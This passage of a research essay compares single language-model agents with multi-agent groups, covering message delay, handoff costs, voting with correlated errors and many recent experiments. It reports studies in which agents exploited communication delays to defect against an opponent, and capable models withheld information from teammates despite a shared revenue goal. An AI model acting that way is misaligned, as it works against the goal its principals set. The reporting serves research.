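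Van Zandt and Radner found that delay doesn't always make larger organisations less efficient, because they can use recent figures for some markets and older ones for others. Size also has benefits, since information about one market may help to predict another, and unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. Whether a firm should keep growing depends on whether these benefits outweigh the loss from delay.

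A hierarchy can reduce the loss by leaving some decisions to lower offices. In Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002), a preliminary draft, the top office divides a budget among regional offices, which divide their shares among the shops below them. The value of information shrinks by a factor b with each period of delay, as it shrinks by r<sup>2</sup> in the wildfire model. A regional office has fewer reports to combine than the top office, so it can use more recent ones. However, with each extra layer, the top office has to set its budgets earlier to give the layers below time to divide them.

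Van Zandt found that the best hierarchies are smaller and leave more decisions to lower offices when the environment changes faster. Faster managers have the opposite effect, which suggests that faster AI systems would favour larger and more centralised organisations. But a fast system's competitors may be just as fast, and if its environment speeds up as much as its managers do, the two effects cancel out. Van Zandt and Radner raised the possibility of faster competitors for firms that use information technology, and the limited evidence they cite linked more technology to smaller firms.

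### How far a message can travel

No message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The table shows how long light takes to cover several distances and how many decisions a slow and a fast machine could make one after another in that time. The slow machine takes five seconds per decision, roughly the time a language-model agent needs to choose an action, and the fast one takes a microsecond, roughly the timescale on which the fastest trading computers react.

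| Distance | One-way light time | Five-second decisions | One-microsecond decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, across a data centre | 0.33 microseconds | Almost none | 0.3 |
| 20,000 km, halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 0.01 | 67,000 |
| Earth to Mars at their closest | 3 minutes | 36 | 180 million |
| Earth to Mars at their farthest | 22 minutes | 264 | 1.3 billion |

Real networks are slower than the speed of light in a vacuum would allow, because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of that speed and the equipment along the way adds delay. If a centre has to send an order back, the exchange takes twice the one-way time.

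For today's language-model agents on Earth, the speed of light hardly matters, because the models take much longer to respond than their messages take to travel. A coordinator that takes five seconds to plan is acting on information at least five seconds old, even if its agents are in the same room. *SyncPlan* (2026) describes how this affects language models that coordinate agents in fast-changing environments. If the model replans too late, the agents carry on with outdated actions, and if it replans too often, it wastes computation replacing plans that were still good. The model can include conditions in its plan, such as waiting for a teammate, but it usually writes them as free text, which the simpler programs that carry out the plan can't reliably check. A prescription of the kind Nayyar and colleagues describe is only useful if the agent can detect when its conditions hold.

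### Would a very fast mind split up?

The software developer Jacob Cannell argued in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011) that communication delay matters relative to the speed of thought. When messages took months to cross a continent, people developed new ideas locally much faster than the ideas could spread, and languages split into dialects and then into new languages. Today a message takes roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds to go around the world, short enough for a conversation, and Cannell thought cultures had begun to converge again.

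An electronic mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would reverse this. A delay of 200 milliseconds would feel like more than two days to it, and it could hold a real-time conversation only with minds in the same building. At a billion times human speed, the same delay would feel like about six years. Cannell argued that the core of a mind would have to fit into a space the size of a desktop computer to think as a unit at that speed. He concluded that a strong singleton, a single decision-making body that no rival can overrule, would be unlikely or impossible in such a world, as would global governments and modern markets.

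A similar argument applies to a superintelligence that grows by adding processors. If every processor works closely with every other, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of processors, and the distances between them grow too. Beyond some size, the system would have to divide its work among parts that compute independently and exchange results only occasionally.

Several readers of Cannell's post objected that an AI with a goal that requires communication could wait for replies and wouldn't have to run at full speed all the time. Waiting allows coordination on slow matters, but not on anything that must be done before the reply arrives. Another reader pointed out that delay is different from bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries per second. A link with a long delay but high bandwidth can still keep two distant libraries identical except for the latest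 additions.

Fast thinking also doesn't by itself make news go out of date. In the wildfire model, the centre's error depends on how much conditions have changed since the report, not on how fast the centre thinks. A survey of rocks on Mars is as accurate after 22 minutes as when it was sent. The ratio Cannell describes matters most when the parts need to know what the others are thinking, as competing traders do. One commenter noted that trading computers already react so fast that they can't usefully communicate with similar machines more than a few kilometres away, because the market changes before the message arrives.

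Even if a large mind had to split in this way, its parts could still have the same goal. Delay limits how much they know about each other's situation, but each part can copy the goal once and keep it. Two copies of a program, one on Earth and one on Mars, could disagree about the state of the world for 22 minutes at a time and still pursue the same outcome. They would be a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Links could also work at different speeds depending on distance, with nearby parts sharing detailed plans and distant ones exchanging occasional summaries.

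The speed of light is therefore a good reason to expect decentralised decisions in a large, fast system, but it gives little reason to expect independent goals. It gives some reason to expect them if the parts can change their own goals, or if the goal is vague enough for each part to interpret differently. Changes could then accumulate locally before the other parts noticed them, as they did in the dialects.

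### Language-model agents with late messages

No experiment published up to October 2026 appears to vary message delay and compare a central system with a network of language-model agents on the same task. The closest is *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), in which two agents with separate goals played a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents chose once per second for a minute. Each earned 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. A change of strategy took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds.

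The researchers told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay. With both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation was highest without delay, dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. At the moderate delays, agents could defect for several seconds before their opponent retaliated. One agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its opponent was patient, and so defected. Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovered at long delays because retaliation was so slow that it left less room for cycles of exploitation and revenge. A simple simulation, in which players mostly copied each other's moves but defected more often as the delay grew, produced the same U-shaped pattern.

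The drop in cooperation fits Friedman and Oprea's (2012) experiments with people, who cooperated more when they could react faster. The recovery is less certain because there were only ten trials per delay, all the agents had the same personality description, and a 20-second delay fits only three times into a one-minute game. Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 2014 that players who observe each other late can still, in theory, sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before responding to what they see.

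The wildfire model assumes that not coordinating causes a fixed loss c, but the loss is probably not fixed when agents have separate goals. A selfish agent can break an agreement and profit until the others find out, while a crew that shares its goal with the others has no reason to do this. Longer delays may therefore harm a network of selfish agents as well as a centre, and the delay at which the network starts to outperform the centre could be longer than the model predicts.

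## What does coordination cost, and when is it worth paying?

In the wildfire model, the crews lose a fixed amount c because they don't coordinate. Real agents can reduce this loss by agreeing who does what and telling each other what they find, but this takes time and computation, and their messages leave out some information. A single agent avoids these problems, but it has to keep everything in one record, and language models often make more mistakes as that record grows.

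### Messages, waiting and duplicated work

The number of communication channels among peers grows much faster than the number of agents, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in groups of agents built on the same model, token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Performance typically rose as the first agents joined, then fell once repeated information and conflicting reasoning outweighed the benefit of additional agents.

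Some waiting is unavoidable because one part of a task needs the result of another. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can finish at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves a related limit for idealised language models. Several agents can shorten the longest chain of reasoning only by communicating more, and they can't cut the total amount of reasoning by more than a constant factor.

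Amdahl's law does not account for the time agents spend coordinating. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how coordination affects speed. They gave teams of one to five agents projects with twenty programming subtasks, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own and negotiated by message. The median team with assigned subtasks was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-organising team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

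The self-organising agents overwrote each other's files, started subtasks before the prerequisites were ready, and spent more rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. Their code failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the assigned teams. But they lost less time to slow members, because a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't finished. Teams also used more computation in both experiments. On the most sequential projects, the assigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

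Mieczkowski and colleagues knew which subtasks depended on others, so the assigned teams started with a good plan that no agent had spent time making. An orchestrator would have to work out the plan itself and might get it wrong, so the difference between 1.36 and 0.88 probably overstates what an orchestrator would save.

### Short summaries and long records

An agent that takes over from another usually receives a summary instead of the full record. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed because of mismatched length settings, and the software kept only a short fragment instead. The agents then repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

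Keeping the full record has its own problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, describes programming agents that reread files and retried failed tool calls as their conversations grew longer. In a pilot study, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems and gave them to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong without the extra text and 6% wrong with about 63,000 tokens of it. But an instruction at the very top asked for a final line in a set format, and the model followed that instruction much less often when the extra text was present. The share of responses without the line rose from 0 to 25.5%, though most of these responses still contained the right number.

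### When dividing the task wins

Anchan and Sen built a model that weighs the cost of long records against the cost of summaries. A task is a chain of L steps, and one failed step ruins it. Let ε(c) be the probability that an agent fails a step when its record is c tokens long. The log-loss of the step is

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)).

For small failure rates, the log-loss is almost the same as the failure rate. Log-losses are useful because they can be added across steps. If the steps fail independently and their log-losses total G, the probability of completing the task is e<sup>−G</sup>.

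Suppose the task description takes c<sub>0</sub> tokens and each step adds k more. At step t, a single agent has a record of c<sub>0</sub> + kt tokens. The alternative is to give each step to a fresh agent that receives the description and a summary of s tokens, so that its record is always c<sub>0</sub> + s + k tokens long. The attention tax at step t is the extra log-loss of the single agent:

a<sub>t</sub> = g(c<sub>0</sub> + kt) − g(c<sub>0</sub> + s + k).

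The handoff tax h is the extra log-loss a fresh agent has because its summary omits something in the full record. One can measure it by running the same steps from both the full record and the summary, then correcting for the difference in length.

The first step needs no handoff, so the advantage of dividing the task is

D(L) = (a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> + … + a<sub>L</sub>) − (L − 1)h.

Dividing a task among fresh agents is better when D(L) is positive, meaning that the average attention tax from the second step onwards is larger than the handoff tax, h. The attention tax never falls as the record grows, so if it eventually exceeds h, there is exactly one crossover length, and dividing is better for every longer task.

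If the agent's accuracy does not depend on the length of its record, the attention tax is zero at every step and D(L) = −(L − 1)h, so the single agent never loses. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion for agents that make full use of their information, as did Ao and colleagues.

### The ledger example

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume that g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and h = 0.02. These numbers are plausible guesses rather than measurements.

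A fresh agent has a record of 1,700 tokens and fails about 1% of the time. The single agent's failure rate rises to about 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. Its attention tax at step t is 0.002t − 0.0035, which first exceeds the handoff tax of 0.02 at the 12th transaction. The first ten handoffs therefore cost more than they save, and later ones have to make up for this. Adding everything up gives

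D(L) = (L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215),

which is positive from 22 transactions on.

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles m transactions, there are fewer handoffs but the records get longer. When log-loss rises by λ per token and the task is long, the best share is about

m = √(2h / λk),

which is √20, or about 4.5, for the ledger. The table shows the probability of getting the whole ledger right with these parameters.

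| Transactions per agent | Ledger of 20 | Ledger of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 12.1% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | – | 0.002% |

With shares of five, dividing the work beats using a single agent once there are eight transactions, rather than 22. Larger shares can also make division worthwhile when accuracy declines only a little with length, because each handoff then benefits several steps. A longer summary lowers the handoff tax but lengthens every later record, so it should grow only until the next token does as much harm as good.

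### A test with one small model

Anchan and Sen then ran gpt-oss-20b on computer-generated ledgers. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an identifier. For example, a transaction might release money that another had frozen up to twelve steps earlier, so the agent had to find the amount in its record or in a note. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous one.

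They first measured the two taxes. The single agent failed 2.7% of transactions when its record was shorter than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was longer than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they ran the same five transactions from a full record and from a note. The agents with notes made fewer mistakes, but after correcting for length, they found a small handoff tax of 0.036. From these measurements, the model predicted that dividing the work would outperform a single agent from a depth of 10 transactions. The table compares its predictions with the results for 100 ledgers at each depth.

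| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These success rates exclude percentage fees, because one mistake in the balance makes every later fee wrong. When Anchan and Sen counted only whether the final balance was right, dividing still did better at every depth, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%. All the predictions in the table were within nine percentage points of the results.

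The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, twice the predicted crossover of 10, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent wins on shorter ones. The prediction was also uncertain, with a range of 6 to 27, and the handoff tax could have been zero. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after completing all the runs, so the close fit is less impressive than if they had made the forecast beforehand. Both systems had the same token limit per step, but the notes used additional tokens. At 20 transactions, the divided system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, though the totals were almost equal at 100.

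### One agent that clears its record

The agents in this test ran on the same model and worked one after another. A single agent could have written the same notes to itself and cleared its record every five transactions, and the model would have processed both setups the same way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a similar method called context-folding, in which one agent branches off to do a subtask, then keeps only a short summary of it. The ledger results are therefore good evidence that short records help, but they don't show a benefit from having several decision-makers. A network can still save time by working in parallel, which one agent can't do however well it manages its memory.

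*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) questions whether long records are the problem. It compared agents on tasks of up to 32 steps while artificially lengthening or shortening their records. Success fell as the number of steps grew. Padding the records did not steepen this decline, but compressing them clearly did. The paper attributes the decline to carrying out many dependent steps.

This conflicts with the ledger test less than it seems to. Compression can remove information that later steps need, which amounts to a high handoff tax, but the ledger notes had to list the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Irrelevant padding also had little effect on arithmetic in Anchan and Sen's pilot, whereas the record in the ledger test filled with material the agent had to search and with the agent's earlier mistakes. Starting afresh from a note removes most of that material and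 most of the mistakes, so the test doesn't show which did the harm.

### Voting and shared errors

Several agents can also attempt the same step and vote on the result. Suppose each agent fails 5.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, a majority of three is wrong 0.9% of the time and a majority of five 0.15%. But agents built on the same model tend to get the same misleading questions wrong, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the agents make.

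Anchan and Sen use a simple model of this, called a common shock. With probability ρ, all the agents give one shared answer, which is wrong with probability ε. Otherwise they answer independently. If B<sub>N</sub> is the failure rate of a majority of N independent agents, the vote fails with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ)B<sub>N</sub>.

If ε is below one half, B<sub>N</sub> approaches zero as N grows, but ρε remains. With a failure rate ε of 5.5% and a correlation ρ of 0.12, the group's failure rate therefore can't fall below 0.055 × 0.12, or about 0.7%. It is already down to 0.8% with five agents, so there is little reason to add more.

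The floor depends on how often a question is so misleading that an agent is more likely than not to get it wrong. The correlation alone doesn't determine this. With the same two numbers but a different pattern of shared failures, the floor could be as high as 3.1%. A single agent could instead use the extra computation to think for longer. A large vote is better if its floor is lower than the error rate that remains however long one agent thinks.

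*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives another way to see the limit. If each of N agents is right with probability p, the variance of the share that are right is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N,

which approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.12, even a thousand agents are only about as informative in this respect as eight independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small pilot to estimate how many members of a group contribute independent evidence, so that developers can tell whether a larger group would help.

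Correlations can be much higher in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's score, and a developer without a benchmark wouldn't know which model to trust instead.

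Mixing different models should help more than adding copies of one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the benefit of each additional identical agent soon fell towards zero. But even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. As models improve, there may therefore be fewer errors for a vote to correct, and it may correct a smaller share of them.

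### The case for many agents

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that groups become more useful as tasks get harder. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps, and its width w, the number of different skills each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability q, it completes a step with probability q<sup>w</sup> and the whole task with probability q<sup>wd</sup>. Suppose N agents attempt each step, and an aggregator picks the right answer with probability r whenever at least one of them has it. The group then succeeds with probability

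[r(1 − (1 − q<sup>w</sup>)<sup>N</sup>)]<sup>d</sup>.

Tang and colleagues print r outside the power, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs need it inside.

In this model, the group's relative advantage grows without limit as depth increases, but levels off as width increases. For example, if each agent completes a step with probability 0.9, and the group has three agents and an aggregator with r = 0.97, the group succeeds at a ten-step task 73% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a hundred-step task, the group succeeds about 1,600 times as often as a single agent, but it still fails 96% of the time.

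For the advantage to be unlimited, the agents must also correct errors at every step. If they can compare only their finished answers, a group of three can't succeed more than three times as often as one agent, however deep the task is. Correcting each step helps for the same reason as the click in Simon's faulty safe, which lets a burglar find the setting of each dial separately.

Tang and colleagues tested their argument with Qwen-2.5-32B on arithmetic problems and short essays, and found that debate helped more on wider tasks and especially on deeper ones. But they didn't give the single agent as much computation as the group, which had several agents, rounds of debate and an aggregator. Their model also assumes that the agents' final answers are independent, which is doubtful when they have just read each other's reasoning. Accuracy in the model doesn't depend on the length of the record,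 and no agent hands work to another, so Anchan and Sen read the result as being about redundancy, with no bearing on whether to divide a task.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and chose each move by vote. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

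If the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of this length has practically no chance of success without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability on very long tasks takes little extra computation as long as each agent takes a single step. If each agent takes several steps, votes have to agree on the whole sequence of moves, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

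Shared errors were still a danger. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that overlong and badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. Discarding those answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took eighteen rounds of voting.

The system shows that unreliable agents can do very long tasks reliably, but it gives little support for decentralised decisions, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and every agent followed it. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test how well language models carry out a plan rather than how well they devise one.

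The puzzle also has an unusually low handoff tax, h. In Anchan and Sen's model, the chance of success over L − 1 handoffs can't exceed e<sup>−(L−1)h</sup>, so a million handoffs are feasible only if h is around one millionth or less. The tax can be that low here because the next agent needs to know little more than where twenty disks are. By contrast, someone who takes over a half-finished negotiation can read all the offers so far and still not know which demands the other side would drop.

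## What do experiments with language-model agents show?

Most tasks are harder to hand over than the Towers of Hanoi and easier than a negotiation. Kim and colleagues tested which tasks suit a group of agents by running the five arrangements described earlier on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one of the nine before they ran the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

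### Where groups gain and lose

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the six sets and the relative change when a group did the same tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrated | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
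| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrated groups raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could follow regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered too little material. However, independent agents achieved about 70% of the gain without an orchestrator, using software that only joined their results together, and peers came within about two percentage points of the orchestrated groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence for dividing this kind of work than for putting one agent in charge of it.

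Every group did worse than a single agent at planning, by 39% for the hybrid and up to 70% for independent agents. In these tasks, an agent has to craft an object in Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The group spent much of its budget on messages, even though the task needed very few steps.

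The 9.2% gain for peers on web browsing amounts to about three percentage points, so it is much smaller beside the financial result than the percentages suggest. On the sixth set, in which agents do tasks by typing commands into a computer, independent agents gained 1.7% and orchestrated groups lost 19.2%. Averaged over all the task sets and group arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

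Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web-browsing tasks. In all three companies' model families, orchestrated groups did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for a group made up entirely of the strong model. This is only one set of tasks, but the results suggest that the workers' own decisions mattered more than the directions they received.

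### How well the results generalise

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the 260 results to predict how well an arrangement would do. On results held back from the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R<sup>2</sup> of 0.373). A much simpler formula that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little to the prediction.

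The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based on capability alone. But these combinations came from the same six task sets as the rest of the data. When the researchers held out a whole task set, the formula predicted success rates poorly, so a developer with a new kind of task can't rely on it much.

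The finding that Kim and colleagues stress most is that groups stop helping once a single agent is good enough. In the formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This falls to zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The position of the threshold is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. There are also exceptions in the averages. Peers gained on office work, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and orchestrated groups lost on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

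The 260 results also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because results from the same task set resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the single agent's success rate remained a reliable predictor, but its coefficient is positive, meaning that tasks that are easy for one agent also tend to be easier for groups. The term for falling returns (coefficient −0.236) was not clearly reliable after the correction.

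The threshold has better support from the software-repair and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted whether a group would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. Each combination used only 20 tasks, so the individual success rates are rough. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right. The threshold gives a reasonable first guess about whether to use a group, but a developer who can test both a group and a single agent should do so.

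### Errors that nobody checks

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for orchestrated groups. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' logs and measure the extra work that errors caused, not the number of failed tasks. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

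The order of the arrangements still makes sense. When agents work independently, any mistake goes straight into the combined result, whereas an orchestrator or a peer may notice it. For example, single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated groups. Checking also created new errors, such as misunderstood messages and two agents taking the same job. These made up 1.8% of cases in orchestrated groups, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

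### What a matched budget leaves out

Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same computation, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that groups needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times the token budget of a single agent, and that a single agent achieved about three times as much success per token as orchestrated or peer groups did. These figures conflict if "tokens" means the same thing in each. If the groups did use more computation, some of their gains came from that, and their losses are stronger evidence against them.

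Matching token use exactly would still leave out elapsed time. Five agents that use 1,000 tokens each cost about as much as one agent that uses 5,000, but they can finish much sooner if they don't have to wait for each other. An investor who needs an analysis before the market opens may prefer the group even if it is slightly less accurate. Price can also differ, because a token from a small model costs less than one from a large model.

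A fixed total also becomes harder on groups as they grow. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns with the formula

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

where n is the number of agents. For ten agents, it predicts about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent in the experiments. If the budget stays the same, very little is left for each turn, and the researchers conclude that each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. This depends on how the agents communicate, though. The formula comes from groups that mostly worked by rounds of debate or reporting, and a group with fewer messages might grow much larger before it ran into the same problem.

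### Software-designed and expert-designed groups

Kim and colleagues chose how to arrange the agents themselves. In several newer frameworks, software decides which agents to create, what role each has and how to combine their answers. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six of these frameworks with the simple alternative of asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The tests covered science, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research.

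Repeated sampling generally did as well as the frameworks or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where some frameworks were clearly better. Jwalapuram and colleagues count repeated sampling as a single agent, but it has no single line of reasoning and works much like five independent agents that vote at the end. The comparison therefore shows that elaborate coordination added little to a group with no contact before the vote, but it is weak evidence about whether one agent beats several.

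In one of the frameworks studied, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so in those cases they had nothing to discuss. Calling every agent an "assistant" worked slightly better than giving them expert roles (54.4% against 53.4%). Another framework searched for the best way to organise the work, and half of its 14 final designs consisted only of asking the same question three times and combining the answers. A third used a checker to choose among many attempts, but the checker usually picked an early one, so the later attempts cost money and rarely affected the result.

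To check whether the tasks were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues designed one that should suit a group of agents. It provides 30 days of share prices for several companies and several investors' trades. The agent must work out when each investor could have reached a target profit and name the investor who could have done so first or last. GPT-5 with repeated sampling solved 57.0% of these problems. The best automated framework improved this by 6 percentage points at almost twice the cost.

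A group of agents that the researchers designed themselves solved 96.5%, at about the same cost as repeated sampling. One agent turns the problem into a structured description. An ordinary program then handles the investors in parallel, using one agent to look up the relevant prices for each investor and another to do the calculations. The program compares the results and names the winner.

This is a gain of almost 40 percentage points, and it fits Anchan and Sen's model, because each agent sees only the few prices it needs instead of a long table. But the researchers divided the work among the agents in advance, knowing exactly how the problems were built. The program also did the final comparison, which the single model had to do in text, so some of the gain may come from the program. The design also needs a fairly capable model. The open model GPT-OSS rose only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and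 GPT-4o didn't improve at all because it made too many mistakes looking up prices and calculating.

Dividing a long text among agents doesn't always improve the answer. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave each document to its own agent and had a coordinator combine the findings. They used 102 questions that each required information from all the documents provided, eleven on average. The group scored 58.1 out of 100, while one model that received every document in full scored 68.0. The group cost 38% as much, partly because its document agents ran on a cheaper model and retrieved short passages. A single agent that also retrieved short passages, but searched all the documents itself, scored 32.8.

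### How teamwork breaks down

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read the logs of several multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group comes from flaws in the system's design or instructions, such as when an agent ignores its role or repeats steps it has already finished. The second group consists of misunderstandings between agents, such as when an agent withholds information the others need, ignores what they tell it, or fails to ask about an unclear request. The third group concerns checking and includes stopping too early and accepting work without testing it properly. A single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early, so only the second group is specific to multi-agent systems.

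Two coding agents working together do worse than one alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). *CooperBench* (2026) tests such pairs on more than 600 programming tasks. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents' changes can clash if they don't coordinate. The agents can message each other, and the test then combines their code and checks whether both features work. On average, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that had to add both features.

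The agents' messages were often vague, late or wrong. Agents broke promises about which part of the code they would leave alone, and misjudged what their partner would do. A single agent avoids these problems because it knows its own plans. The tasks are a hard case for groups because one agent can comfortably do the work alone. We can't infer from them how two agents would compare with one on a project that one agent couldn't finish.

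A model's ability to work alone is a poor guide to how well it works with others. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of agents had to agree on a path through a maze when each could see only part of the map. Models that solved mazes well alone often did much worse in pairs, even when their partner was a copy of the same model. Splitting information between agents can make some loss unavoidable, but these agents could describe everything they saw to each other, so an ideal pair would have done as well as a model working alone.

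Some failures are hard to explain as a lack of skill. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate inability from unwillingness, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Clear rules for exchanging information roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information.

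This is a problem for the assumption that agents with the same instructions form a team, since their behaviour may not follow the common goal they were given. But the result doesn't show that the models had selfish goals. A model might withhold information because it learned in training to treat similar situations as competitive, or because no other agent asked for it.

### Coordination through a shared record

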